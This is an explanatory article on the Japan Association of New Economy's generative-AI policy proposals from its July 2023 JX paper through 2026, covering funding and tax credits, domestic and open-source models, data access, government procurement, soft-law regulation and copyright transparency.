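# The Japan Association of New Economy's proposals on generative AI after ChatGPT

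## JANE and its July 2023 policy paper

The Japan Association of New Economy (JANE; in Japanese, Shin Keizai Renmei) is a business association of mainly internet and technology companies. Hiroshi Mikitani, who founded the online retailer Rakuten, leads it. On 10 July 2023, just over seven months after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, JANE submitted a policy paper to Fumio Kishida, then prime minister of Japan and leader of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). In the paper, titled "JX (Japan Transformation) Policy Proposal" in English (the JX proposal), JANE asked the state to support AI with funding and regulatory reform, and to help write international rules that would let people make full use of it.

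ChatGPT is an example of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. In 2023, a Japanese company could try to build such a system, which takes a great deal of compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models), or use one that somebody else had built. Some of JANE's members are builders, but far more would only be users, which is useful context for its requests.

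### An association of founders

JANE gives 1 June 2012 as its founding date, but it began in February 2010 as the Japan e-business Association, according to *Introduction*, a page on its English website. The original association aimed to make Japan more competitive through the internet and e-business. It took its present name in June 2012 to include new industries outside e-business. Mikitani has been representative director since February 2010, according to Rakuten's company profile *Hiroshi Mikitani*. Rakuten also supports the association, according to *JANE celebrates 10 years of transforming Japan* (2022), published on the group's own news site, Rakuten Today.

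Mikitani's deputy is Susumu Fujita of CyberAgent, an internet company, and the other directors run firms such as the freelance marketplace CrowdWorks. In a spring 2023 brochure, JANE (2023) stated that it had about fifty board members and executives and that more than half of them had founded their companies. It calls itself an organisation "where entrepreneurs gather".

Membership fell from 553 companies on 1 January 2025 (JANE, 2025) to 506 on 28 February 2026 (JANE, 2026). JANE's autumn brochure (2025) gives two totals for 30 September 2025, 533 on one page and 525 on another. Joining is cheap for a company of any size, at ¥200,000 a year with no entry fee, but the board has to approve each applicant.

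The member list in the autumn brochure includes more than technology companies. Among the members are Japanese AI developers such as Preferred Networks and PKSHA Technology, the Japanese arms of Microsoft, Oracle, Salesforce and Tencent, and also Japan Post, the restaurant chain Kura Sushi, builders and cram schools. The supporting members include MUFG Bank, a rice shop and the Canadian embassy. The list dates from September 2025, so it is only a rough guide to the membership in July 2023. Still, an association with such varied members would presumably find it easier to agree that AI should be cheap and easy to use than to agree on whose AI the state should fund.

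Much of JANE's work is relaying requests between its members and the ministries. When officials consult it on planned policies, it surveys its members and replies with comments and requests for deregulation. Since 2018 it has also run seminars in the Diet, Japan's parliament, where member companies present their businesses to legislators.

### How JANE differs from Keidanren

Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation, is the older federation of big business, and The Japan Times (2024) describes it as the country's top business lobby. JANE's account of its own origins does not mention Keidanren. The two organisations differ most plainly on tax. In December 2024 Keidanren urged the government to raise taxes on the rich, in the name of a "virtuous cycle of growth and distribution". JANE's standing position is that the top rate of personal income tax should be cut from 55% to 40%, and that heavier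 taxation of high earners' financial income is a punishment that would drive wealthy people and investors out of Japan.

They also differ in standing. Keidanren hosted the meeting of business federations from the G7 countries in Tokyo in April 2023. Keidanren's *B7東京サミット2023* (2023) records that Prime Minister Kishida spoke at the meeting, in Keidanren's own building, and that the programme ended with the federations handing him their joint recommendations. JANE had no such role and had to hold its own event if it wanted ministers to attend.

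This contrast does not extend to AI. Both lobbies wanted Japan to use more of it, and Keidanren was not the more cautious of the two. Keidanren's *AI Utilization Strategy II For an AI-Powered Japan*, published in October 2023, has chapters on the "proactive utilization" of AI, on risks such as those to intellectual property, and on Japan's ability to develop AI itself. It covers the subject at much greater length than JANE's paper of that year, which gave AI a few lines among many other topics.

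### The spring of 2023

Japan's AI policy was moving quickly by the time JANE wrote those lines. An LDP project team led by the legislator Masaaki Taira had published an AI strategy in April. On 26 May, a new government panel of experts, the AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議), published a provisional list of issues, *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023).

Japan chaired the G7 summit in Hiroshima on 19–21 May, between the publication of these two documents. The leaders agreed on the "Hiroshima AI Process", talks that were to produce a common view on generative AI before the end of the year. Nikkei (2023), an advertising supplement published in July, interpreted this as an attempt to have the G7 lead on international rules. It also gives a fair idea of what worried Japanese readers at the time: false answers, fake news, copyright infringement, and the loss of white-collar jobs. Anyone who wanted the government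 to favour use over restriction had a reason to speak up that summer and an international process to cite.

### From an anniversary slogan to the prime minister

The "JX" in the paper's title predates ChatGPT. JANE adopted "Japan Transformation" as a slogan for its tenth anniversary in June 2022. It held a celebration and, as Rakuten News Network's *JANE Promotes "JAPAN TRANSFORMATION" on 10th Anniversary* (2022) reported, published a book with the same title. Mikitani said on that occasion that the government had begun to listen to JANE.

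JANE set out the programme behind the slogan in *JAPAN TRANSFORMATION* (2022), published on 28 December 2022. ChatGPT was then about four weeks old, and nothing in the document suggests that JANE had noticed it. The document mentions AI once, listing it with data and the "internet of things" (everyday objects with a network connection) as a foundation of the coming digital economy. JANE instead wanted the state to leave more to the private sector, cut taxes and encourage "new combination", its term for innovation that comes from bringing people, companies and ideas together in new ways. It gave Texas, which has no personal income tax, as an example of a place that draws companies away from high-tax California. It also asked for a basic law on immigration and a single act to remove the rules and taxes that hold back Web3, a label for internet services that run on blockchains (shared records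 with no central owner). JANE then saw Web3 as Japan's chance to make up for its "digital defeat" by foreign platforms.

The December document contains two ideas relevant to JANE's later proposals on AI. One is that Japan should take an active part in making international rules and stop accepting an agenda set by other countries. The other is a dislike of what JANE called "pre-emptive regulations", meaning detailed statutes passed before anyone knows what the problem is. JANE preferred something closer to the common-law approach, in which courts develop much of the law case by case. Neither idea was originally about AI. About six months later, when JANE asked for a Japanese role in AI rule-making, it was applying its existing views on regulation to a new technology.

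In its press release, JANE's *Released JANE 10th Anniversary Policy Proposal*, the association announced that it would lobby the government on the whole package. The next visible step was "JX Live! 2023", an event in Tokyo on 3 July 2023 with an audience of about 400. JANE's *Event Report* describes three roundtables, each of which matches one part of the later paper:

- On innovation, Mikitani moderated a discussion between Yasutoshi Nishimura, the minister of economy, trade and industry, a member of the upper house, two investors and Fujita. They talked about opportunities for women, tax incentives for skilled foreigners, and deregulation for AI and other digital technology.
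- On AI and Web3, the speakers were Taira, Miku Hirano of the company Cinnamon, Joichi Ito of the internet company Digital Garage, and Yuki Uchiyama, a JANE executive officer who heads the company Hottolink.
- On green transformation, the speakers included Miki Yamada, state minister of the environment, whose attendance the Ministry of the Environment's *Photo Report* (2023) confirms.

JANE first mentions ChatGPT in its account of the AI roundtable, where it wrote that interest in data technology had grown rapidly since ChatGPT's release and complained that people in Japan had sometimes focused too much on the downsides of new technologies and missed their economic potential. Taira had chaired the LDP team that wrote the April strategy, and he discussed the same subject at JANE's roundtable a week before JANE sent its requests to an LDP prime minister. Either side could have taken ideas from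 the other, so a resemblance between JANE's paper and the party's policy is weak evidence of who influenced whom.

JANE had the text ready by 10 July. In its notice, *Submitted “JX (Japan Transformation) Policy Proposal”* (2023), JANE said it had used the discussions of 3 July "as a reference", which leaves unclear how much came from the speakers and how much JANE had already meant to ask for. The notice includes a picture of Mikitani handing the paper to Kishida but doesn't report Kishida's reply. JANE's 2025 brochure dates the submission to 11 July, but the notice and the paper itself both give 10 July, which is the more reliable date. The English notice did not appear until 22 September, so foreign readers came to the paper late.

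### Three parts, and a small share for AI

The full English text of JANE's *JX (Japan Transformation) Policy Proposal* (2023) is about three pages long. It has a short foreword, followed by seventeen numbered points under three "messages". Most points are a sentence or two long, with no budget figures for AI, no draft legal wording and hardly any argument.

The opening message has eight points on making Japan an "innovation powerhouse" that attracts people, knowledge and capital. It repeats much of JANE's December programme, including lower income tax and an open debate on immigration, and adds a culture that forgives failure and a target such as producing female Nobel laureates. Three of the points mention AI. Two pair it with digital transformation (DX), the move of business and government onto digital systems. In the third, on recruiting skilled people, AI is listed with science and digital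 technology in general.

JANE mentions AI in three of the six points in its message on AI and Web3. It forecasts that AI and Web3 together will take capitalism to a new stage, suggests that both could help sell Japanese pop culture, food and tourism abroad, and makes the request about international rules. The other three points are about Taiwan's use of Web3 in local government, the need to think about global markets, and a general call to mobilise spending, tax reform and deregulation for the next technological revolution.

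The last message has three points on green transformation (GX), the shift to a low-carbon economy, none of which involves AI. JANE wanted public support to move from older industries to ones such as electric vehicles, and private-sector experts to have a say in how the money is invested.

JANE mentions AI in six of the paper's seventeen points, and only the point on international rules is about AI alone. Neither the English paper nor JANE's Japanese original, *ＪＸ（Japan Transformation）宣言* (2023), uses the terms "generative AI" or "ChatGPT" or mentions chips or data centres. The Japanese title has "declaration" in place of "policy proposal". The Japanese text also has a line, missing from the English, about technologies that could help society adapt to climate change, and it is slightly more specific on tax, with a request for a cut in the top rate. The paper's date, its reference to the Hiroshima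 AI Process and the roundtable behind it make it fair to treat the paper as a response to the arrival of ChatGPT, but JANE never states that connection in it.

JANE's one-page Japanese summary, *JX (Japan Transformation) 宣言*, gives some idea of what the association thought most important. It has seven bullet points, and the top two are income tax and immigration. The list includes the request on AI rules but omits the request for special state support for AI, which in hindsight looks like the more expensive and consequential of the two.

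No separate JANE paper or consultation response on generative AI from 2023 is known, so any account of what it wanted that year has to rest on the July text. JANE did start an "AI Community" in November 2023, but mainly for members to show each other how they build and use AI, with policy proposals only "when needed". Its earliest known stand-alone response on AI is *「AI事業者ガイドライン案」に対する意見書* (2024), a comment of 19 February 2024 on the government's draft AI guidelines for business, which are soft law, meaning guidance with no direct legal penalty. Even then JANE reserved its final opinion and passed on remarks from individual members, which suggests that seven months after writing to Kishida it had not yet settled on a detailed position. AI moved to the centre of JANE's programme only later. It was the main theme of JX Live! on 28 July 2026, as JANE noted three weeks afterwards when it released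 its *JX (Japan Transformation) Proposal 2026* (2026).

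## What JANE asked for on AI use, data and computing power

In one sentence of its July 2023 paper, JANE asked the government to give AI and digital transformation "special treatment", with strategic support including money and regulatory reform. It did not say how much money it wanted, which ministry should pay, or whether the money should go to companies that build AI or those that buy it. JANE also asked for a rethink of two rules that make new spending difficult in Japan, single-year budgets and caps tied to the previous year's figure, but only in the part on green transformation.

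JANE also wanted the government to commit itself to AI and digital infrastructure "without backtracking". The infrastructure it meant was My Number (the identity number that the state assigns to each resident), base registries (the official reference records on which other databases draw) and systems for moving data between organisations. None of this is specific to AI, although an AI system in a tax office would need such records. To keep the commitment, the government would mostly have had to finish work it had already begun. JANE (2020) had already asked for base registries and a much better My Number system two years before ChatGPT.

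The English and Japanese versions differ on talent. In English, JANE proposed using people from overseas "for the time being" and wrote that the development of domestic talent "will follow". The Japanese is closer to "from abroad for now, plus training at home", which suggests doing both at once, and the English summary also joins the two with a plus sign. The Japanese is presumably the better guide to what JANE meant. In either version, the state's immediate task would have been to make Japan more attractive to foreign specialists, mainly through the paper's proposals on tax and immigration, while it reconsidered what schools and universities teach.

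The point about Taiwan's local governments concerns Web3, not AI, so the July paper contains no programme for AI in ministries or local government. It also sets no target for computing power. JANE returned to most of these gaps over the next three years and filled some much better than others.

### Tax breaks in place of a budget

JANE still named no sum for AI in its later requests, but it did specify the form of support. In *デジタル経済化の進展と政策要望* (February 2025), it asked for a higher research tax credit for companies that set up AI laboratories, a credit for some or all of the cost of adopting AI, and a temporary credit on the salaries of highly qualified AI staff.

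One of its reasons was the cost of securing computing power. JANE warned in the same document that Japan was on course to become a colony of the "hyperscalers", the companies that own very large numbers of servers. It cited an estimate that Japan's deficit in digital services had grown from ¥2.1 trillion in 2014 to ¥6.7 trillion in 2024. But it did not ask the state to build or buy a specific amount of computing capacity, nor did it set such a target in its 2025 and 2026 comments on the government's AI plan.

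Those comments concern the AI Basic Plan, which the government drew up under its 2025 law on promoting AI. In the first set, *「人工知能基本計画骨子・人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の適正性確保に関する指針骨子」に対する意見書* (2025), JANE asked for a further tax break that would let companies deduct more than they had paid for AI software. It had taken the idea from an Italian scheme and had earlier suggested a 200% rate for certain medical, logistics and communications systems. At that rate, a company that spent ¥100 million could deduct ¥200 million from its taxable profits over the life of the software. If it paid tax at 30%, the extra deduction would save it ¥30 million in tax.

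Tax deductions don't help companies without profits, and many startups have none. JANE therefore proposed letting companies carry unused research credits forward for five years and paying the credits in cash to those with a long run of losses. It said less about the waste of giving relief to companies that would have bought the software anyway, and it did not estimate what the measures would cost the treasury.

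Relief on AI laboratories and salaries would also be worth most to companies that already have many AI laboratories and staff. Rakuten's AI team had grown to 1,000 people by the end of 2025 and had thousands of Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg's *Rakuten AI Boss Diverges From Big Tech in Prioritizing Low Cost* (2025).

JANE's position on talent changed more than its position on money. Mikitani is a member of the Digital Society Initiative Conference, a council of the government's Digital Agency (JANE, *Submitted Comments at the Digital Agency's "12th Digital Society Initiative Conference"*, 2026). On 22 May 2026 he submitted an opinion to the council that gave domestic training and foreign recruitment equal weight. He asked for guaranteed classroom time for AI literacy in compulsory education, mandatory AI training for teachers, and designated "Super AI High Schools". For foreigners he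 again proposed lower taxes, this time on inheritance as well as income.

A month later, in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026), its comments on a draft of the AI Basic Plan, JANE said the main obstacle was a different shortage, of people in Japan who understood both AI and the workplace in which it had to operate. It argued that people would learn this more through secondments and joint projects than in lectures. This explains what an association of mostly AI users needs more convincingly than the general appeal for "AI talent" in 2023.

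### Small models, then borrowed ones

In 2023 JANE had no view on what kind of AI Japan should build. In October 2024, after that year's JX Live! event, it published *JX宣言2024* (2024), which proposed "lightweight AI × Japanese-language data × real-world industries". JANE reasoned that foreign companies already dominated the largest language models, so Japan's best chance was to build smaller, faster ones, train them on good Japanese text and use them in fields such as robotics, manufacturing and healthcare.

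The declaration also saw an advantage in Japanese companies' often-criticized habit of putting everything in writing, because it gives them a great deal of text on which to train a model. JANE wanted companies to use these internal documents and to keep the corrections that illustrators and other creators make to AI output, since those are valuable data too. JANE thought Japanese firms were slow to adopt generative AI because they are bad at changing how they work and because employees have a vague fear of losing their jobs.

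JANE was blunter in its November 2025 comments on the outline of the AI Basic Plan, writing that all-out competition in foundational AI was not realistic and that Japan had no global IT service of its own. It recommended using existing AI well and adapting it. JANE wanted concentrated investment where Japan was already strong, for instance in combining voice AI with high-quality hardware, and products that would sell abroad rather than protection for the home market.

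One week later, on 4 December, Mikitani (2025), in *デジタル社会の更なる活性化に向けた意見*, asked the government to actively support establishing "sovereign AI". He did not define the term, which usually means AI that a country can run and control without relying on foreigners. He scored the United States at 100 and Japan at 20, behind China and South Korea, but gave no source. It is unclear how a country that can't compete in foundational AI could have sovereign AI.

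In his opinion of May 2026, Mikitani argued that Japan should develop domestic AI on top of global open-source models, meaning models that their developers publish for others to run and modify. He considered domestic AI important for economic security and for keeping Japan from becoming an "AI colony". But he thought foreign companies were improving their models so quickly that Japan would fall behind if it insisted on making everything at home. He therefore asked the government to keep supporting domestic AI built on open-source models, provided it raised no security problem, and to use such AI itself.

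JANE took the same position in July 2026. *JX（Japan Transformation）宣言2026* (2026) rejected a spending race with the United States and China and called for cheap, efficient models specialised in Japanese and in companies' own data. The declaration came out of a JX Live! discussion whose speakers included Katsuya Uenoyama, head of PKSHA Technology and a JANE officer, and Ting Cai, Rakuten's chief AI and data officer. JANE's head of policy, who is also a general manager in Rakuten's public affairs department, moderated the discussion.

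### Rakuten's model and the meaning of "domestic"

Rakuten had a direct interest in the May request. On 17 March 2026 it released Rakuten AI 3.0, a Japanese-language model with about 700 billion parameters (values learned in training). Rakuten (2026) called it the largest high-performance AI model in Japan. The state had paid part of the training cost through its GENIAC programme. Rakuten said it had drawn on "the best from the open source community" but did not name a base model.

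Developers soon found that the Rakuten model's configuration file listed its type as "deepseek_v3". DeepSeek is a Chinese company, and its V3 model has 671 billion parameters. KOCPC, a technology blog, called the Rakuten model a repackaged DeepSeek and accused Rakuten of omitting DeepSeek's licence and adding a notice only later. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported on the same file in more neutral terms. Neither is a strong source, but anyone can download the file and check it. "Repackaged" probably goes too far, since the file shows which design Rakuten used but not how much its own data and training added. Two months later, Mikitani was asking the state to keep funding this kind of model.

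That is a reason to examine his argument closely rather than dismiss it. Other companies also build on existing models. On METI's GENIAC website, Nomura Research Institute describes a plan for medium-sized industry models based on several open-source models. Fujitsu and the Canadian company Cohere developed Fujitsu's Takane from a Cohere model, according to *Local LLM Development by Japanese Companies*, a post on the personal blog CodeNote. The Digital Agency was still willing to treat Takane as domestic.

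In December 2025 the Digital Agency invited Japanese companies and research institutes to offer language models for Government AI, the system through which civil servants use generative AI. According to the agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026), the models had to be developed in Japan. Applicants could build on another model, but they had to state whether they had done so or had started from scratch.

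The digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, nevertheless singled out PLaMo Translate for praise. Preferred Networks developed the model entirely in Japan, from design to training, without building on a foreign one. Matsumoto said it produced natural Japanese and handled the peculiar vocabulary of official documents well. Preferred Networks is also a JANE member, so Mikitani's argument against doing everything in Japan favoured one member's commercial strategy over the opposite strategy of another.

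A model like PLaMo has practical advantages. The agency asked applicants how they had collected their training data, kept out pirated material and complied with copyright and privacy law. A company that trained its model from scratch can answer from its own records, while one that built on another developer's model can answer only for what it added, unless that developer has been unusually open. The agency also tested each applicant's model on 50 unseen questions, including some about Japanese history and the government's official positions, where a foreign developer's choices might well affect the answers. And a company that relies on another developer's open model can keep running the version it has downloaded, but has no right to the next one.

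Speed and cost, however, favor building on a foreign model. Rakuten (2025) reported savings of up to 90% from using its model in its own services, although that figure isn't a comparison with a model trained from scratch. The better argument is that a Japanese company starting from a strong foreign model can use its limited compute for the Japanese-specific work.

JANE's comments of June 2026 suggest how it would deal with the security objection. It wanted the government's definition of "AI sovereignty" to cover where an AI system runs, in what environment and under whose control, as well as who owns the data, model and compute. It also recommended confidential computing, which protects data even during processing. These measures would stop outsiders from reading a ministry's files, but would not address a bias or hidden flaw already in the model. Mikitani also did not say who should judge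 the safety of a given foreign model or whether a Chinese one could pass. His case seems stronger than the security objection for ordinary office work, but it is incomplete for defence or critical infrastructure.

The Digital Agency announced in *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* that it would run Takane, PLaMo 2.0 Prime and NTT Data's tsuzumi 2 on a Japanese cloud service. From September to November 2026, civil servants would compare answers from different models without knowing which was which, and choose the one they preferred. This test can provide evidence of whether the Japanese models are good enough to use, but not of whether their foundations are safe.

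### Data: whose, and on what terms

In its 2023 paper, JANE asked for "data distribution infrastructure" in brackets, without giving details. The outline of the AI Basic Plan later promised more data sharing between companies and between the public and private sectors. In November 2025 JANE asked the government to explain what data this meant, what the benefit would be, where the data would be held, who would have access and how the shared systems would operate. These are reasonable questions, but JANE did not offer its own answers to the difficult ones, such as who should have access. It also asked the government to add finance to the priority sectors, which already included medicine, education, farming and construction.

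A week later, Mikitani was more definite. He wanted the government and its agencies to let Japanese companies train AI on the Japanese-language data they hold. This would cost the state little and be a real help to anyone building a Japanese model, including Rakuten and PKSHA. He did not discuss how to handle personal or confidential material in the data.

JANE mainly wanted fewer restrictions on the use of personal data. In February 2025 it asked for wider exceptions to the consent requirement, for example for statistical uses and fraud prevention, and it strongly opposed fines under the privacy law. By June 2026 the government had a bill with both a consent exception for AI development and a system of fines, and JANE complained that the limits of each were unclear.

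### Public procurement

JANE's most practical proposals concern government purchasing. When a ministry wants an AI tool to search its files, officials traditionally write a detailed specification, obtain a budget for one fiscal year, hold a tender, and pay after the supplier has delivered a system that the ministry then owns. This method suits a building or a custom-made database, but not cloud software (software as a service, or SaaS), where the supplier runs one product for all its customers, changes it constantly and charges a subscription.

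The Startup Association, a Japanese industry group, interviewed members that sell to public bodies and heard that contracts still required them to transfer copyright, even in software they had developed beforehand. A startup that agreed would give up the copyright in the product it sells to its other customers. Suitable contract templates already existed, as the Cabinet Secretariat's *国・地方スタートアップ連携実務者会議における主な御意見・御提案* (2025) records, but many offices kept using the old ones.

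Money is another obstacle, because the supplier has to pay its staff for months before the ministry pays it, and a one-year budget gives it no assurance of a second year's work. Rigid specifications and demands for a track record also favour firms that have done government work before. The Digital Agency (2022) found that limited entry by small firms and startups led to single-bidder tenders and concentrated orders among a few large vendors.

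JANE first published proposals on government IT purchasing in April 2014, long before ChatGPT. It followed them with *調達制度改革に関する論点整理と提言*, an undated paper from after December 2014, which argued that single-year budgets give neither side a reason to save money. It also argued that a single tender for a whole IT system makes little sense, because estimates can be wrong by a factor of four in either direction. In 2020 JANE asked for "Japan First" in government procurement. The 2023 paper doesn't cover procurement, which is strange because government demand is one of the few things the state can direct towards AI without passing a law. In *JX（Japan Transformation）宣言2025* (2025), JANE returned to the subject and argued that large government orders would do more for startups than subsidies alone.

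The comments of June 2026 apply all this to AI. JANE supported the government's plan to lead by adopting AI itself, but wrote that excessive specifications, track-record requirements and the assumption of single-year, buyout contracts kept good Japanese cloud software out. It asked the government to write the following changes into the AI Basic Plan:

- procurement that assumes the use of cloud services;
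- adoption in stages, starting with a small trial;
- payment linked to results;
- a set share of negotiated contracts, which a ministry can award without an open tender.

The ministry in the example could then subscribe to a search tool for one office, see whether staff found files faster, and extend the contract if they did.

By then others had raised similar concerns. The IT Federation of Japan (2026), which represents about 5,000 companies, wanted phased payments and orders reserved for small and local firms. In April the government had acknowledged, in the Cabinet Office's *政府調達促進パッケージ（案）* (2026), that critics blamed late payment, deposits and slow procedures for keeping startups out. The government already had a 3% target for purchases from new small businesses and a route for negotiated contracts with startups.

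Negotiated contracts are the weak point of the proposal. The Ministry of Finance says open competition is the rule because the government is spending taxpayers' money, and that suppliers must be chosen fairly and transparently. JANE conceded in its older procurement paper that negotiated contracts had led to collusion between officials and suppliers, and it suggested more transparency and lower switching costs to prevent this. It left these safeguards out of its 2026 comments. Startups also fail more often than large vendors, a risk the Digital Agency raised in 2022. The agency suggested that a large company could take responsibility for the contract and bring in startups as subcontractors. That would protect the contracting ministry but leave the large vendors in charge.

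Some of JANE's members would gain more from reform than others. Cloud-based procurement would help both Japanese software startups and foreign-owned members such as Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce. The chairman of Oracle Japan is one of JANE's officers. JANE's comments refer to "domestic" suppliers, but none of the four changes would exclude foreign ones.

Mikitani's own proposal for AI models also conflicts slightly with the complaint about single-year contracts. In May 2026 he asked the government to review the models in Government AI every year and invite new ones, so that it would not depend on one supplier or fall behind the technology. Annual reviews would help newcomers and probably civil servants, but a startup that had just won its first government customer would have to win it again a year later.

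## What JANE asked for on AI rules

JANE's July 2023 paper made one request about AI rules, asking the government to recognise AI's problems, draw up rules on the premise that people would use AI to the full, and promote those rules abroad through the Hiroshima AI Process and other channels. The paper did not say what the rules should contain, but over the next three years JANE took positions on most of the topics they might cover, from copyright to compensation for harm.

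### What "use to the full" meant

The Japanese text is stronger than the official English. JANE used the verb *tsukaitaosu*, which combines "use" with "knock down" and means using something to its limit. JANE's English version translates this as rules that will "enable humans to make the best use of AI". Making the best use of a tool can include leaving it alone at times, which *tsukaitaosu* does not suggest. In the Japanese, rule-makers also start by assuming heavy use, while the English treats good use as a result the rules should produce. An official who started from the Japanese premise would ask how to make widespread use safe, and would have little reason to ask whether some uses should happen at all.

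JANE was asking for a kind of rule. In the paper, it did not reject binding law or explicitly call for a moratorium on new AI rules. Strict testing requirements would fit its request, provided people could still use AI widely. But JANE named neither a problem nor a rule to deal with it, so almost any policy short of a ban would also fit.

Others in Japan wanted the government to start from the risks. The Communist Party newspaper Akahata called for legislation and "strict restrictions" on ChatGPT in its 15 April editorial, *Calls are growing in Japan for rulemaking on use of ChatGPT* (2023). Its main concern was privacy, because the data behind such systems included a great deal of personal information and nobody told the people concerned how companies would use it. Akahata pointed to Italy, whose data protection authority had suspended ChatGPT until it complied with EU privacy law.

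JANE is not known to have replied. The two positions are closer than they look, since people could use ChatGPT as heavily as they liked again once it met Italy's conditions. They differ in that the Italian approach keeps the company out until it complies, whereas on JANE's premise people would presumably keep using the service while officials worked on the rules. Akahata also complained that Japan's privacy law existed mainly to help companies use data. JANE later asked for wider exceptions to consent, which would have taken the law further in that direction.

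### Soft law, duties and penalties

In its October 2024 declaration, JANE asked for AI rules to consist mainly of soft law, with the minimum necessary "hard law" (binding statutes), because the technology changes quickly. It also recorded a complaint, raised in the discussion behind the declaration, that foreign companies that ignored Japanese rules had taken over the market in another, unnamed industry while Japanese companies obeyed them. JANE wanted guidelines on which uses of AI were safe, so that companies would be less anxious about adopting it.

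JANE gave a fuller version three months later, in its response to a government study group's draft interim report on AI legislation. The cover of the response, *「AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見書* (2024), is dated 23 January of Reiwa 6 (2024), but this must be a mistake for 2025. The response refers to the government's AI guidelines for business as already published, but JANE was still commenting on a draft of them in February 2024.

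In this response, JANE opposed penalties because they might discourage research and innovation. It wanted the law to work instead through "certain duties and responsibilities". It accepted that the government needed a way to investigate malicious companies, and asked officials to consider requiring providers to tell consumers when a service uses AI. It was wary of a Japan-only certification scheme because earlier schemes had raised costs and kept startups out. It also wanted to leave credit scoring, which the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk, to Japan's existing lending laws.

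Without penalties, an investigation that found serious wrongdoing could have an effect only through some other law. JANE answered that existing law should already cover most serious violations of people's rights. This is less convincing for companies abroad, since JANE itself had complained that foreign companies ignored Japanese rules. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no penalties either, as One Asia Lawyers Group noted in an August 2026 newsletter.

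### The copyright exception

On copyright, JANE mainly wanted Japan to keep its existing law. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, whose present form predates ChatGPT, generally lets developers train AI on other people's works without permission or payment. *Japanese Law Issues Surrounding Generative AI* (2023), by the law firm Clifford Chance, explains how the provision works.

Copying a protected article is ordinarily infringement, but Article 30-4 allows it for "information analysis", which means extracting language, sounds or images from a large body of material to compare or classify them. Under this exception, a startup could copy a million web articles to train a Japanese chatbot and then sell the chatbot, because commercial use is covered.

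The exception does not apply if the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner, for example if the startup copied a database that its owner sells for this kind of analysis. The startup also must not intend to "enjoy" the works, which here means using them for the thoughts or feelings they express. Under draft guidance issued by the Agency for Cultural Affairs in early 2024, the exception would not cover a developer that retrained a model on a few pictures by one illustrator so that the model would reproduce her creative expression. Even if the training was lawful, the chatbot's output can infringe copyright if it is similar to an existing article and relies on it.

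JANE's strategy of training small models on good Japanese text depends on cheap access to that text. If developers had to negotiate with every publisher, illustrator and website, large foreign companies could presumably afford this more easily than a Japanese startup could. In October 2024 JANE therefore called the law one of Japan's strengths and asked the government to prevent a "swing back" towards tighter rules.

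JANE gave its fullest answer to creators in its February 2024 comments on the draft guidance. It described a virtuous cycle in which creators produce good work, developers train on it, and the two create something new together. It also hoped the government would help build a market in licences for training data. But Article 30-4 weakens that market, because a developer has little reason to buy a licence for an article it can lawfully copy for free. Publishers could still sell closed archives or cleaned-up datasets. JANE did not explain how an illustrator would get paid if all her pictures were on a public website and she had no such archive or dataset to sell.

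JANE also asked for a clearer line between an artist's style, which anyone may imitate, and creative expression, which the law protects. It objected to a passage in the guidance on accidental copying. Under that passage, if a model had trained on a work and then produced something similar, the user would normally be presumed to have relied on the work, even if they had never seen it. JANE warned that this would make people afraid to use AI and that developers might have to publish full lists of their training data to reassure them. The worry is fair, since users seldom know what a model was trained on. But if users don't bear the risk of an infringing output, it falls on the developer or the creator.

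These requests for more detailed guidance fit poorly with JANE's view in December 2022 that courts should develop much of the law case by case. A comment on Meiji University's website, dated 12 February 2024, was closer to that earlier view, arguing that courts should settle the meaning of Article 30-4 in real disputes and that the draft dealt too much with hypothetical ones. JANE's change is understandable, however, because a company about to train a model can't wait years for a judgment.

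### Transparency and the intellectual property code

The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association has called for protection of news content from generative AI since May 2023. Creators object partly because developers use their work without consent. Jiji Press' *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data* (2026) gives this concern as the background to a new government code. The Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), an anti-piracy body, told a government panel in April 2026 that even when AI output closely resembled an existing work, the owner could hardly prove that the developer had trained on it. The training may be lawful, but the proof still matters because the output infringes copyright only if it relies on the existing work. CODA therefore wanted developers to disclose training data, although it preferred to try a voluntary code before penalties.

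In November 2025, JANE's *Submission of Comments on the Draft Outline* (2025) accepted that transparency was important but warned that the details could become "excessive regulation". JANE did not object to voluntary disclosure, and in the full comments it asked the government to encourage companies to publish transparency reports. Two weeks later, it asked for lighter duties on companies that offer services than on those that develop models. It also questioned whether the government should add watermarking, which marks content as AI-made, after such a short consultation.

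The main dispute was over a draft code on intellectual property and transparency. It works by "comply or explain", so a company either follows each principle or gives its reason for not doing so. The draft had three principles:

- Companies publish an outline of their models, training data and measures to protect intellectual property.
- They answer rights holders who are preparing legal action and ask whether particular web addresses were in the training data.
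- They answer similar questions from users who have generated something and want to check it.

JANE summarised its objections in *Submission of Comments on the Cabinet Office's Draft Principles and Code* (2026) and repeated them at length in a March 2026 filing. Its best objection concerned companies that build services on somebody else's model. A startup that offers a customer-service tool based on an American model may have no way of knowing what the developer trained the model on. JANE wanted such companies to disclose only what they control, such as how they chose the model.

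JANE argued that if developers disclosed details of a model's architecture or web crawlers (programs that collect pages), they would give away trade secrets and help attackers. It also feared that rights holders would use the code to get around the courts. A court can order a party to hand over documents and order the other side to keep them secret, whereas under the code the person asking would only have to promise not to misuse the answer.

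JANE also argued that the code would do little for creators. An illustrator, it said, gains nothing from a description of a model's architecture and wants to know whether the developer used her work and how to stop infringing copies. This is a good criticism of the general disclosures, but the individual inquiries would have helped her find out whether her work was used. JANE wanted developers to be free to refuse to say whether a given web address was in their data.

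JANE had also become less supportive of robots.txt, a file that lists which pages of a website crawlers should avoid. In February 2024 it wrote that most developers respected the file and welcomed guidance that would encourage this. In 2026 it stressed that the file was meant for purposes such as managing server load, and opposed treating it as an absolute barrier to collecting data.

JANE even complained about the pressure that soft law can create. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, had begun mentioning AI governance in its guidelines, and JANE feared that a company that explained instead of complying would look dishonest. The fear is plausible but awkward for an association that prefers soft law, because soft law depends on such pressure for much of its effect.

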